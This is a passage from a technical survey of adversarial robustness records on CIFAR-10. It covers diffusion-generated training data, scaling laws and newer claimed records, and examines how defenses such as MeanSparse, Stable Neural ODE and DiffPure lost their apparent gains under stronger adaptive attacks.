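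The bound favours generators that are close to the real distribution, but the distance is hard to estimate from samples. Sehwag and colleagues therefore used a substitute that they called ARC. They trained a network to tell real images from generated ones while an attacker perturbed both. Without the attacker, even a four-layer network could spot the output of every generator almost perfectly. As the attacker's budget grows, accuracy falls towards 50%, and it falls sooner when the two distributions are close. ARC is the area between the accuracy curve and the 50% line:

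$$\mathrm{ARC} = \int_0^\infty \left(\text{accuracy at budget } \varepsilon - \tfrac12\right) d\varepsilon.$$

DDPM had an ARC of 0.06 and the next best generator, StyleGAN, had 0.32. The other five ranged from 1.09 to 1.55. Ranking the seven generators by ARC gave the same order as ranking them by robust accuracy, though seven generators on one dataset is a small test.

The usual measure of image quality did worse. The Fréchet inception distance, or FID, compares the averages and the spread of two sets of images in the feature space of a recognition network, and lower is better. Gowal and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 with a million images from each of five generators:

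| Generator | FID | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 54.44% |
| Gaussian for each class | 117.62 | 55.37% |
| VDVAE | 26.44 | 55.51% |
| BigGAN | 13.78 | 55.99% |
| StyleGAN2 | 2.57 | 58.17% |
| DDPM | 3.15 | 60.73% |

StyleGAN2 has a better FID than DDPM, but DDPM images raised robust accuracy by 2.6 points more than StyleGAN2 images did. A nearest-neighbour test suggested that StyleGAN2 had slightly memorized its training set, which FID does not penalize.

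### The scores in order

Two more papers complete the sequence. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, switched to a newer generator, and Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Principles*, redesigned the network. The table gives AutoAttack scores from RobustBench and the dates on which the papers first appeared:

| Date | Source | Network | Added images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
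|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | Previous record | WRN-70-16 | 500,000 real | 91.10% | 65.88% |
| March 2021 | Rebuffi and colleagues | WRN-106-16 | 1 million generated | 88.50% | 64.64% |
| March 2021 | Rebuffi and colleagues | WRN-70-16 | 500,000 real | 92.23% | 66.58% |
| April 2021 | Sehwag and colleagues | ResNeSt-152 | 10 million generated | 87.30% | 62.79% |
| October 2021 | Gowal and colleagues | WRN-70-16 | 100 million generated | 88.74% | 66.11% |
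| February 2023 | Wang and colleagues | WRN-28-10 | 20 million generated | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| February 2023 | Wang and colleagues | WRN-70-16 | 50 million generated | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2023 | Cui and colleagues | WRN-28-10 | 20 million generated | 92.16% | 67.73% |
| August 2023 | Peng and colleagues | Redesigned WRN-70-16 | 50 million generated | 93.27% | 71.07% |

The DeepMind groups also ran the MultiTargeted attack on their own networks, which lowered the four scores from 2020 and 2021 by at most 0.06 points. On the networks trained with generated images, Square Attack found no adversarial examples that the gradient attacks had missed, so there is no sign of gradient masking.

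Generated images were not the only improvement in March 2021. Rebuffi and colleagues also revived CutMix. Earlier researchers had found that such tricks did not help adversarial training, but they do help in combination with weight averaging. CutMix stops robust accuracy from falling late in training, which leaves many equally good versions of the network to average. The scores for a WRN-70-16 separate the two effects:

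| Training images | Ordinary cropping | CutMix |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only | 57.17% | 60.07% |
| With 1 million generated | 63.58% | 64.20% |
| With 500,000 real | 65.88% | 66.56% |

Generated images added 6.4 points with ordinary cropping and CutMix added 2.9, but the gains overlap because both reduce overfitting. Half a million real images still raised robust accuracy by over two points more than a million generated ones did.

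RobustBench has no entry for the network in the first row, although its 60.07% is about two points higher than the score of any listed network trained only on the original images. The long plateau for such networks on the leaderboard therefore partly reflects which models developers submitted.

### Twenty-three months at 66.58%

The 66.58% network held the overall record for 23 months, from March 2021 to February 2023. The record for networks trained with extra real data had stood still for 17 months in 2019 and 2020. Gowal and colleagues came within half a percentage point of 66.58% in October 2021 by generating 100 million images and training for 2,000 epochs.

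Researchers had no obvious way to raise robust accuracy further by adding real images. In 2020, selecting a second half million images from 80 Million Tiny Images had produced no measurable gain, and by 2021 the collection was no longer available because it contained offensive images, as Gowal and colleagues noted.

While the overall record stayed flat, the best scores in two narrower categories improved. Among networks trained without outside images, the best score rose from 64.64% to 66.11% during 2021. For the smaller WRN-28-10 trained with generated images, it rose from 60.75% to 63.44%. After October 2021, neither score changed by more than half a point until Wang and colleagues published their results.

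The plateau ended when Wang and colleagues switched to a better image generator. They replaced the DDPM images with images from the elucidating diffusion model (EDM), which other researchers had released in 2022, and otherwise kept almost the same training procedure as Rebuffi and colleagues. EDM had an FID of 1.97 against 3.17 for the DDPM, though people cannot tell the two models' pictures apart.

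The fairest comparison is with the 66.11% network from October 2021, since both are WRN-70-16 networks trained for 2,000 epochs with batches of 1,024 images. The newer network used half as many generated images, yet its robust accuracy was 4.58 points higher. Its clean accuracy rose by 4.51 points to 93.25%, about 1.5 points below an undefended network's. Some of the gain may come from changes other than better image quality. Wang and colleagues also softened the training labels slightly, which added 0.5 points in their own tests, and they used a version of EDM that generates images for a requested class, so the labels did not have to come from a classifier.

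### How many images, and how good?

Wang and colleagues varied the number of EDM images while holding the rest of the training fixed, on a WRN-28-10 trained for 400 epochs. The second column below gives the AutoAttack score of the version that did best on held-out images, and the third gives the score at the end of training:

| Generated images | Best version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.37% | 45.29% |
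| 50,000 | 55.71% | 48.85% |
| 100,000 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 200,000 | 59.91% | 59.11% |
| 500,000 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 5 million | 64.05% | 64.05% |
| 10 million | 64.19% | 64.28% |
| 20 million | 64.27% | 64.16% |
| 50 million | 64.53% | 64.51% |

Robust overfitting lowers robust accuracy by 9 points when no generated images are used, and it is gone once training includes 500,000 of them. Increasing the number of images a hundredfold from there adds less than 2 points. Five repeated runs with a million images had a spread of 0.12 points, so the small differences near the bottom of the table mean little.

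The training was too short to use tens of millions of generated images, so the flat results at the end of the table do not prove that sets that large are useless. In 400 epochs with 70% generated images, a network processes 14 million of them, so most of a set of 50 million would go unused.

Longer training makes a larger difference, and much of the value of generated images comes from making it worthwhile. With 20 million generated images and batches of 2,048, the final score rose from 63.84% after 400 epochs to 65.63% after 800, 67.10% after 1,600 and 67.30% after 2,400. Without generated images, extending training from 400 to 800 epochs lowered even the best version's score, from 54.57% to 53.13%.

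It also takes a lot of computation. At the speeds that Wang and colleagues report, training the WRN-28-10 for 2,400 epochs takes almost six days on four A100 graphics processors. The 70.69% network needed nearly two weeks on eight of them. Wang and colleagues called it inefficient to need millions of images for such a small dataset.

To test quality, they trained the same WRN-28-10 on a million images from different versions of the generator:

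| Generator | Sampling steps | FID | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 diffusion model, original sampler | – | 10.06 | 60.53% |
| The same model with EDM's sampler | 20 | 2.98 | 61.46% |
| EDM without class labels | 10 | 2.637 | 61.92% |
| EDM without class labels | 20 | 1.963 | 62.45% |
| EDM with class labels | 10 | 2.477 | 62.81% |
| EDM with class labels | 20 | 1.824 | 63.35% |
| EDM with class labels | 40 | 1.883 | 63.03% |

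Wang and colleagues concluded that a low FID leads to high robust accuracy. That holds within each version of the model, but not across the whole table. EDM with class labels at 10 steps gives higher robust accuracy than EDM without them at 20 steps, despite a clearly worse FID. One likely reason is that images from the version without labels are labelled by a classifier, which is wrong about 4% of the time on real test images. Given this and the StyleGAN2 result, FID is a fair guide for choosing settings within one generator but a poor one for choosing between generators.

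### A changed loss and a redesigned network

The two remaining gains of 2023 were much smaller. In *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, Cui and colleagues split the Kullback–Leibler term in the TRADES loss into separate parts and adjusted them. RobustBench lists their WRN-28-10 at 67.73%, 0.42 points above Wang and colleagues' network with the same architecture and number of generated images. Clean accuracy was 0.28 points lower. The robust accuracy gain is larger than the usual variation between training runs, but about a tenth of what the new generator had contributed.

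Peng and colleagues changed the network instead. They searched for good designs on ImageNet and then applied them to CIFAR-10. A residual network consists of several stages, each with a depth (its number of blocks) and a width (its number of channels). One of their rules is to keep the ratio of width to depth, averaged over every stage except the last, between 7.5 and 13.5, the range of the most robust designs. A standard WRN-70-16 has 11 blocks in each of its three stages, with 256, 512 and 1,024 channels, so its average ratio is $(256/11 + 512/11)/2 \approx 35$, which makes it much too wide for its depth by this rule.

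Peng and colleagues also used smooth activation functions and added squeeze-and-excitation blocks, which strengthen or weaken each channel according to the content of the whole image. An earlier study had found that these blocks reduce robustness on CIFAR-10. Peng and colleagues traced the disagreement to the factor by which the block compresses its information. The earlier study had tried only a factor of 16, and robustness falls as the factor grows.

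In their paper, the redesign raised the robust accuracy of a WRN-70-16 trained with generated images from 65.02% to 66.33%, a gain of 1.31 points. On the leaderboard, with 50 million images, the redesigned network leads Wang and colleagues' network by 0.38 points. This set the record, but the smaller gain suggests that architecture matters less when data and training are better.

### Do generated images count as extra data?

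RobustBench marks all these generated-data networks with a cross in its extra-data column, meaning that they use none. The argument for this is that the method needs no outside images, so anyone with the 50,000 training images can train the generator and the labelling classifier and repeat the result. Wang and colleagues describe generated images as a learned form of data augmentation, and nobody counts a cropped or mirrored photograph as extra data. On this view, the cross is correct, and the results marked with it show how much robustness researchers have obtained from one fixed set of images.

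The objection is that the column no longer compares networks trained under similar conditions. It puts the 57.20% network of October 2020, trained on 50,000 images, in the same category as the 70.69% network, which had a thousand times as many to draw on. The second network also depends on a separate diffusion model that other researchers had spent years improving, partly by competing for the lowest FID on CIFAR-10 itself. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) found that such models can also help through their internal representations. Matching a classifier's representations to those of a diffusion model improves adversarial training beyond what synthetic images achieve alone.

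Generated images can also carry information from real images outside the training set. TinyImageNet is a small subset of ImageNet with 200 classes. When Wang and colleagues trained EDM only on TinyImageNet, a million of its generated images raised robust accuracy from 21.56% to 23.40%. With an EDM trained on all of ImageNet, robust accuracy was 31.30%. Most of the gain from 21.56% to 31.30% came from the additional real photographs used to train the generator.

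The cross is therefore accurate about where the information came from if the generator trained only on CIFAR-10, but it is a poor basis for comparing training methods. Three categories based on the training images would be clearer. At the end of 2023, the best scores were 60.07% for networks trained on the original images alone, 66.58% with extra real images and 71.07% with generated ones.

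## What has been gained since 2024, and how much of it is established?

The best robust accuracy that has held up rose from 71.07% in August 2023 to 73.71% in April 2024, and it has not risen since. Researchers have reported three higher scores, but an adaptive attack lowered one of them from 75.28% to 73.10%. The other two come only from their developers' own tests, and RobustBench lists neither model.

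| First reported | Model | Reported score | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | WRN-94-16 | 73.71% | AutoAttack result on RobustBench |
| October 2024 | The same network with MeanSparse | 75.28% | Adaptive attack lowered it to 73.10% |
| 2025 | ViT-L/2, a vision transformer | 74.97% | Developers' own AutoAttack run |
| June 2026 | The WRN-94-16 with a distance-based classifier | 76.4% | Developer's own attacks on a quarter of the test images |

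### How to spend a training budget

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained the 73.71% network as part of a study of how best to divide computation between a larger network and more training images, *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). They used almost the same training method as Wang and colleagues used for their 2023 network. They trained wide residual networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million generated images. The images came from three generators at seven levels of quality, some deliberately poor, with FIDs from 35.54 to 1.65 (lower is better).

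They then fitted a formula to the networks' test losses under attack. If $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training examples, the loss is

$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{B}{D^{0.23}} + E, \qquad B = 9.89\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{-0.28}, \qquad E = 0.48\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{0.16}.$$

The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the training set grows. $E$ depends only on image quality, so neither kind of growth reduces it. A second fit gives accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack as $1.2575 - 0.7496\,L$, where $L$ is the loss.

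The record network has 366 million parameters and was trained on 500 million examples. With the best generator's FID of 1.65, the formula's three terms are 0.059, 0.075 and 0.561, and the predicted accuracy is 73.6%. This PGD attack usually leaves accuracy about a point higher than AutoAttack does, so the formula slightly underestimates the real network's accuracy.

The sizes of the terms also explain why further scaling helps so little. Halving the first term would take about 18 times as many parameters, and halving the second would take about 20 times as many images. Even an infinitely large network with unlimited images of this quality would reach only about 84% accuracy under the PGD attack. With perfect images, the limit is about 90%, and Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching it would take $10^{30}$ floating-point operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 modern graphics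 processors.

According to the formula, the network and the training set should grow at nearly the same rate when the images are good. With ten times the computation, the network should have about three times as many parameters and train on 3.3 times as many examples. For the worst images, another of the group's fits allocates most of any extra computation to a larger network, because the network learns little from additional bad images.

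By this standard, the 2023 network was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this by using the same total computation to train a smaller network, WRN-82-8, which has 79 million parameters compared with the 2023 network's 267 million. The smaller network scored 71.59%, against 70.69% for the larger one. Their compute formula implies that the smaller network processed about 340 million examples, compared with 100 million for the larger one.

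The record network used a larger budget:

| | Wang and colleagues, 2023 | Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Network | WRN-70-16 | WRN-94-16 |
| Parameters | 267 million | 366 million |
| Different generated images | 50 million | 300 million |
| FID of the generators | 1.82 | 1.65, 1.76 and 1.82 |
| Examples processed in training | 100 million | 500 million |
| Training computation, by the 2024 cost formula | $2.1 \times 10^{20}$ operations | $1.4 \times 10^{21}$ operations |
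| Clean accuracy | 93.25% | 93.68% |
| Robust accuracy | 70.69% | 73.71% |

The better division of the compute budget accounts for about 0.9 of the 3.02 points between the two networks. The other 2.1 points took nearly seven times as much computation. Most of that computation goes to attacking the training images. An ordinary training update takes about as much computation as three passes of an image through the network. An adversarial update takes as much as 27 passes: 20 for the ten PGD steps, one for the network's output on the unmodified image, two to compute the TRADES loss and four for its gradient.

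Each batch contained one real image for every seven generated ones, but the real images turned out to matter little. A network that trained on 300 million generated images and no real ones scored 71.7%, which would itself have been a record. (The generators had learned from the real images, of course.)

In a small accompanying study, three members of the research group tried to label the 2,629 attacked images that the record network got wrong. Their answers imply that humans would classify about 90% of the attacked test set correctly.

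### MeanSparse and the 75.28% claim

MeanSparse is meant to make a trained network more robust without retraining it. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (*MeanSparse*, 2024) first applied it in June 2024 to Peng and colleagues' network, raising its AutoAttack score from 71.07% to 72.08%. In October they applied it to the WRN-94-16, raising its score from 73.71% to 75.28%. Clean accuracy fell by less than a tenth of a point.

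The method works on a network's channels, each of which records how strongly one learned feature appears at each position in the image:

1. Freeze the trained network's weights.
2. Run the training images through the network and record the mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$ of each channel $c$ at the activation functions.
3. Choose a constant $\alpha$, which sets how wide a band around each mean to flatten.
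4. Insert an operator at the activation functions that replaces every value inside the band with the mean:

$$h_c(a) = \begin{cases} \mu_c & \text{if } |a-\mu_c| \le \alpha\sigma_c, \\ a & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Amini and colleagues argue that small variations around the mean carry little information about an image's content but can be exploited by an attacker. Suppose a channel has a mean of 0.50 and a band of 0.10 on either side. If an attack pushes a value from 0.45 to 0.58, the operator returns 0.50 for both, so the change has no effect.

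The operator can also amplify a perturbation. If a value moves from 0.59 to 0.61, it leaves the band and the output jumps from 0.50 to 0.61, so a change of 0.02 becomes one of 0.11. Whether the network gains robustness depends on how often an attacker can find such crossings. Ordinary gradient attacks are bad at finding them because the operator's gradient is zero inside the band. Thermometer encoding had the same weakness in 2018.

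Amini and colleagues acknowledge that their operator masks gradients, and they also tested it with Square Attack, which uses no gradients, and with an adaptive attack of their own. Both tests showed a gain, but they ran both only on a ResNet-18, a much smaller network. Under the adaptive attack, the ResNet-18 scored 51.56% without the operator and 53.56% with it.

The gain under Square Attack is weak evidence. That attack left the 2017 network with 53.10% accuracy when gradient attacks left it with about 44%, so it misses many adversarial examples even on a network with useful gradients. The adaptive attack is better evidence, but only for the ResNet-18. The record claim concerns a different network, and RobustBench now lists adaptive results for both of the large networks with MeanSparse. These attacks combine both versions of APGD with BPDA, the technique that broke thermometer encoding:

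| Base network | Base alone, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, APGD and BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues' WRN-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues' WRN-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |

Both networks score lower with MeanSparse than without it, by 2.13 and 0.61 points. These scores are upper bounds, and a better attack might still lower the base networks' scores, so the results don't prove that MeanSparse makes a network less robust, but they remove the evidence that it helps. On the larger network, the adaptive attack found adversarial examples for 218 more test images than AutoAttack did, which exceeds the claimed improvement of 157 images.

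AutoAttack's built-in warning did not trigger for either network. The warning depends on Square Attack finding adversarial examples that the gradient-based attacks missed. It cannot reliably catch an error of two or three points, which is as large as a year's progress at the top of the leaderboard.

### A vision transformer at 74.97%

The next claim is more plausible because it involves no added operator and no unusual gradients. Wu, Song and colleagues adversarially trained a vision transformer (*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, AAAI 2025). This different kind of network cuts an image into small squares and processes each square using information from all the others. Theirs uses squares of two by two pixels, so a CIFAR-10 image becomes 256 squares.

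Transformers had done poorly on this test. The best one on RobustBench, from 2022, scores 57.58%. Wu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, since a transformer can fit very detailed patterns and 50,000 training images are too few to prevent overfitting. To counter this, they used the 50 million generated images that Wang and colleagues had already published, along with the TRADES loss, weight averaging and ten PGD steps per image.

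To measure how much the generated images matter, they trained the smaller of their two transformers for 1,000 epochs on different mixtures. The robust accuracies below come from a 40-step PGD attack, so they are higher than AutoAttack would give:

| Share of generated images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 10% | 88.89% | 62.63% |
| 20% | 91.28% | 66.73% |
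| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 80% | 94.17% | 73.52% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

Training with generated images adds almost 17 points, and adds nearly six even when they make up only a tenth of each batch. Wu and colleagues conclude that transformers need more data and do best when 90% of the batch is generated, compared with 80% for wide residual networks. The broad pattern supports the claim about data better than the claim about the 90% share. The scores at 80%, 90% and 100% differ by at most 25 test images, and with only one training run per setting, that difference could be due to chance.

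For the main results they used 80% generated images and varied the size of the network and the length of training. These are AutoAttack scores:

| Network | Parameters | Epochs | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-70-16, Wang and colleagues | 267 million | 2,000 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| ViT-B/2 | 85 million | 2,000 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| ViT-L/2 | 302 million | 2,000 | 94.75% | 72.17% |
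| ViT-B/2 | 85 million | 6,000 | 94.92% | 72.52% |
| ViT-L/2 | 302 million | 10,000 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

With the same generated images and number of epochs, the large transformer beats the wide residual network by 1.48 points. Training it five times as long adds another 2.80 points, although one of the paper's tables lists the final score as 74.94%, a difference of three images. The longer training therefore contributed more than the new architecture, but the architecture may have made such long training worthwhile. At the reported speed, the 10,000 epochs take about 43 hours on a TPU v4-256, a cluster of Google's AI processors.

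The transformer and the network from Bartoldson and colleagues each processed 500 million examples in training. The transformer scored 1.26 points higher even though it had fewer parameters and trained on a sixth as many distinct generated images, from a slightly worse generator. Wu and colleagues expect Bartoldson and colleagues' newer images to improve the transformer further, but they could not test this because the images had not been released when they submitted their paper.

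The transformer was trained with the Lion optimizer because the standard method, stochastic gradient descent, works badly on transformers. Switching a WRN-28-10 to Lion raised its score only from 67.31% to 67.42%, so the optimizer alone does not explain the transformer's lead.

A weakness of the study is that the group kept no images aside for validation. It tuned the amount of label smoothing and the weight of the TRADES penalty by comparing AutoAttack scores on the test set. This can inflate a result, but probably not by much here, because all the settings they tried scored between 70.52% and 71.31%, and the final network then gained far more from size and training time.

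The larger reservation is that the 74.97% comes from the developers' own run of AutoAttack. RobustBench did not list the model in April 2026, more than a year after publication. The model appears to fit the leaderboard's rules, so if its developers shared the weights, one standard evaluation could confirm a new record. Until then, 74.97% is the strongest unconfirmed claim, and there is no specific reason to think it is wrong.

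### A classifier that looks at the whole batch

The highest claimed accuracy, 76.4%, comes from *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Kai Wang, 2026). Like MeanSparse, the method modifies a network that someone else trained. It replaces the last step, which turns an image's features into a label.

Let $z$ be the list of features that the network computes for an image. An ordinary last layer has a weight vector $w_j$ for each class $j$ and gives that class the score $z \cdot w_j$. A distance-based classifier stores a typical feature list $p_j$ for each class, called a prototype, and picks the class with the nearest one. If an attacker shifts the features by $e$, the two scores change by these fractions:

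$$\frac{|e\cdot w_j|}{|z\cdot w_j|} \qquad\text{and at most}\qquad \frac{\|e\|}{\|z-p_j\|}.$$

When there are many features, $z$ is nearly perpendicular to the weight vectors of most classes. On ImageNet, Kai Wang measured an average angle of 90.01 degrees for wrong classes and 66.81 degrees for the right one. The denominator on the left is then close to zero, so a small shift causes a large relative change. He argues that distances are harder to attack because they don't have this problem.

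The argument has a gap because the predicted label depends on which score is highest, not on how much each score changes relative to its size. Adding 100 to all the ordinary scores would make every relative change tiny without changing any predicted label. Kai Wang concedes that the analysis covers only individual scores and leaves open the effect on the label.

Distances are also worse at telling similar classes apart, so the method combines both kinds of classifier:

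1. The ordinary last layer gives every image in the current batch a provisional label.
2. For each class, the method averages the features of the images with that provisional label.
3. A learned linear formula combines this average with a stored prototype built up during training.
4. Each image gets the label of the nearest combined prototype.

Kai Wang left the existing networks' weights frozen and trained the new classifier for one epoch on CIFAR-10. It raised robust accuracy on all four networks, at some cost in clean accuracy:

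| Base network | Clean accuracy, before and after | Robust accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| LAS-AT, a 2022 WRN-70-16 | 85.3% → 82.8% | 58.0% → 63.6% |
| Cui and colleagues, WRN-28-10 | 92.9% → 91.8% | 67.7% → 69.8% |
| Wang and colleagues, WRN-70-16 | 93.4% → 92.0% | 71.3% → 72.9% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, WRN-94-16 | 93.7% → 91.9% | 74.1% → 76.4% |

These scores come from a lighter test than AutoAttack, with 2,500 of the 10,000 test images, 40 attack steps instead of 100, and no FAB attack. Kai Wang estimates that the lighter test adds about half a point to every score, which fits the result for a network that scores 74.1% here and 73.71% on the leaderboard. The base networks were tested the same way, so the lighter test matters less when comparing columns. The 2.3-point gain is about 58 of the 2,500 images.

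A more serious question is whether the attacks worked on the new classifier. A tiny change to an image can flip its provisional label, which makes the prototypes shift abruptly, and Kai Wang acknowledges that this obfuscates the gradients. An early version that relied on the batch averages alone had no real robustness. His protocol therefore runs gradient attacks on two substitutes for the real model, one with the original last layer and one with a version of the new classifier that uses smooth provisional labels, and tries the resulting images on the real model. It then attacks the real model with Square Attack and reports the lowest accuracy.

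This evaluation is more careful than most of those that failed before 2020, but it has a known weakness. Its gradient-based attacks use a smooth substitute for the model's predictions as well as its gradients, and attacks of this kind sometimes failed in Athalye and colleagues' tests. In the final protocol, only Square Attack uses the real model's outputs to guide its search.

A separate problem is that the label an image gets depends on the other images in its batch, whereas robust accuracy assumes that a classifier gives each image one answer. The same image might be labeled correctly in one batch and incorrectly in another. An attacker who could submit some of the other images would have another way to move the prototypes, which the protocol does not test. It is also unclear what the score would be if images were classified one at a time. The only non-zero batch average in the paper's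 formula would then be the image's own features.

AutoAttack also stops attacking an image once an attack succeeds, which relies on the model classifying each image independently. If predictions depend on the other images in the batch, a perturbation that succeeded in one batch may fail in another, so the recorded successes are unreliable.

The 76.4% is therefore not comparable with the leaderboard scores, even if every attack was as strong as possible. Computing the batch averages once, from a fixed set of unmodified training images, would be a small change that makes it comparable. The classifier would then give each test image a single prediction, and anyone could attack it in the usual way.

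### The leaderboard in 2026

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, surveyed RobustBench in July 2026 and found 98 robust models for CIFAR-10 at this budget, none dated later than 2024. The survey ranks models by the AutoAttack column, which puts MeanSparse first at 75.28%. RobustBench's own ranking also counts adaptive attacks and puts the WRN-94-16 first. RobustBench's maintainers describe AutoAttack and adaptive attacks as complementary and invite outside researchers to submit adaptive results.

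Research has continued since the last new leaderboard entry, and the transformer and the distance-based classifier both came later. Readers can therefore no longer use the leaderboard to tell which model is best, and a newer model may already hold the record.

Bunzel mainly examines how much clean accuracy these models lose. The best ordinary classifier in the survey labels 99.50% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. The 98 robust models average 87.49%, a gap of about 12 points, but the ten most robust average 93.65%, a gap of under six. Much of that smaller gap comes from comparing different architectures. Bunzel estimates the accuracy of an ordinary WRN-70-16 at 95.34%, the figure for a similar network, because nobody had published the exact one. Wang and colleagues' network scores only about two points lower.

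Two ensembles from 2024 trade some robustness for clean accuracy by combining a robust network with an ordinary one. They reach about 95.2% clean accuracy, the highest on the leaderboard, with robust accuracies of 69.71% and 68.06%. The transformer would beat both ensembles on both measures, with 95.76% clean and 74.97% robust accuracy.

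## Do claims still fall now that there is a standard attack?

AutoAttack made a basic test of robustness cheap, but it did not end inflated claims. Four defenses published between 2021 and 2024 had first results of about 70% or more on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. All four had faced AutoAttack, and all four lost ground when other researchers attacked them again:

| Defense | Year | First result | Later result |
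|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Neural ODE | 2021 | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| DiffPure, with a WRN-70-16 | 2022 | 71.29% | 45.31%, with one test per attacked image |
| Sabre | 2024 | attacks succeed on only 11% of images | 0% |
| Ensemble everything everywhere | 2024 | 72% | 10.9%, on a retrained model that scored 61.8% under AutoAttack |

These are known failures, so they don't reveal what share of recent claims is wrong. They do reveal what a fixed attack can miss.

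### Stable Neural ODE

Stable Neural ODE adds a block near the end of a trained network. The block uses an image's features as the starting point of a differential equation and follows the solution towards a stable point. If nearby starting points lead to the same stable point, a small perturbation should shrink as the solution approaches it.

The version on RobustBench builds on Rebuffi and colleagues' WRN-70-16, which scores 66.58% alone. With the block, it scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, more than a year before any network passed 70% with a score that held up. The maintainers then tested the full model on images made to fool the original network without the block. These images lowered its score to 64.20%, so AutoAttack had missed adversarial examples for 708 test images. An attack that ignores part of a defense should not beat one that uses all of it, and RobustBench now flags the AutoAttack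 result as potentially unreliable.

Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, traced the same problem to the way attacks had computed gradients. The usual choice for such a block is the adjoint method, which gets the gradient by solving another differential equation backwards. This saves memory, but small numerical errors in the solver can spoil the result. Lee and Kim differentiated through the block directly instead, using a version built on a less robust network:

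| Base network | Without the block | With the block, first result | With the block, later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuffi and colleagues' WRN-70-16 | 66.58% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| Network tested by Lee and Kim | 53.69% | 57.76% | 49.28% |

The block appeared to raise each network's robust accuracy by more than four points, but under the better attacks both networks scored lower with it than without it.

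### Cleaning images with a diffusion model

Diffusion-based purification leaves the classifier alone and cleans each image before classifying it. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced the best-known version, DiffPure. It first buries the attacked image $x_a$ in random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha}\,x_a + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\epsilon.$$

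A diffusion model then removes the noise in many small steps, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. With DiffPure's settings for CIFAR-10, $\alpha$ is about 0.90, so the noise in each colour value has a standard deviation more than five times the largest change an attacker may make.

Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise always brings the distributions of clean and attacked images closer together in Kullback–Leibler divergence. But too much noise hides what the picture shows, and the diffusion model may then turn a cat into a convincing dog. *NADD* (2026), a later purification method, calls this purification error.

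DiffPure scored 70.64% with a WRN-28-10 and 71.29% with a WRN-70-16, when the best network on RobustBench scored 66.58%. Both results come from 512 test images, so their margin of error is about four points. DiffPure is randomized, so RobustBench's rules exclude it. To test adaptive attacks, Nie and colleagues ran AutoAttack on the whole defense, averaged each gradient over 20 random draws, and used the adjoint method because ordinary differentiation through so many diffusion steps needs too much memory.

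The adjoint method was again a weak point. Lee and Kim measured 74.38% robust accuracy for the WRN-28-10 under a PGD attack that used it. They then computed gradients through a shortened cleaning process, which fits in memory, and kept the full process for the final prediction. Accuracy fell to 46.84%.

AutoAttack was also the wrong attack for this defense. Lee and Kim's results for three defenses with a WRN-28-10 reverse the usual order:

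| Defense | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, Gowal and colleagues (2021) | 66.01% | 63.38% |
| DiffPure | 46.84% | 63.60% |
| Lee and Kim's improved purification | 55.82% | 70.47% |

AutoAttack is a stronger test than PGD on the adversarially trained network, as intended, but on DiffPure it leaves accuracy almost 17 points too high. PGD used 200 steps and averaged over random draws for the purification methods, compared with 20 steps for the deterministic network. In *DiffAttack*, Kang, Song and Li (2023) pointed to one likely difficulty with randomness. A model may misclassify an image once by chance, so an attack that stops at the first error can leave an image that the model usually classifies correctly. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, also left DiffPure's accuracy too high, at 82.81%.

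Kang and colleagues computed gradients through the full process by storing the intermediate images and recomputing one segment at a time. They also added a loss that pushes the cleaning process away from the path along which the noise was added. Robust accuracy under their attack was 46.88% with the WRN-28-10 and 45.31% with the WRN-70-16. An attack in *ADBM* (2024) gave a similar result.

### How many chances does the attacker get?

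DiffPure may label the same image differently on different runs, so its score depends on how often the tester runs it. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) argued that a single run understates the risk from an attacker who can resubmit an image. It counted an image as misclassified if any of ten purifications led to a wrong label, and repeated this check at every step of the attack.

*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, NeurIPS 2025) examined both the gradients and the counting. It found bugs in all the earlier software that attackers had used to compute exact gradients, and these bugs had made the defense look stronger than it was. In one case, rounding made the time steps in the gradient calculation differ slightly from those in the cleaning process. Over a process as long as DiffPure's, the relative error in the gradient reached 100%.

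The table lists the results for DiffPure at 8/255. The figures for *DiffHammer* and for *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) are those that Kassis and colleagues cite:

| Evaluation | Network | Purifications tested | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, 2022 | WRN-28-10 | one | 70.64% |
| Nie and colleagues, 2022 | WRN-70-16 | one | 71.29% |
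| Lee and Kim, 2023 | WRN-28-10 | one | 46.84% |
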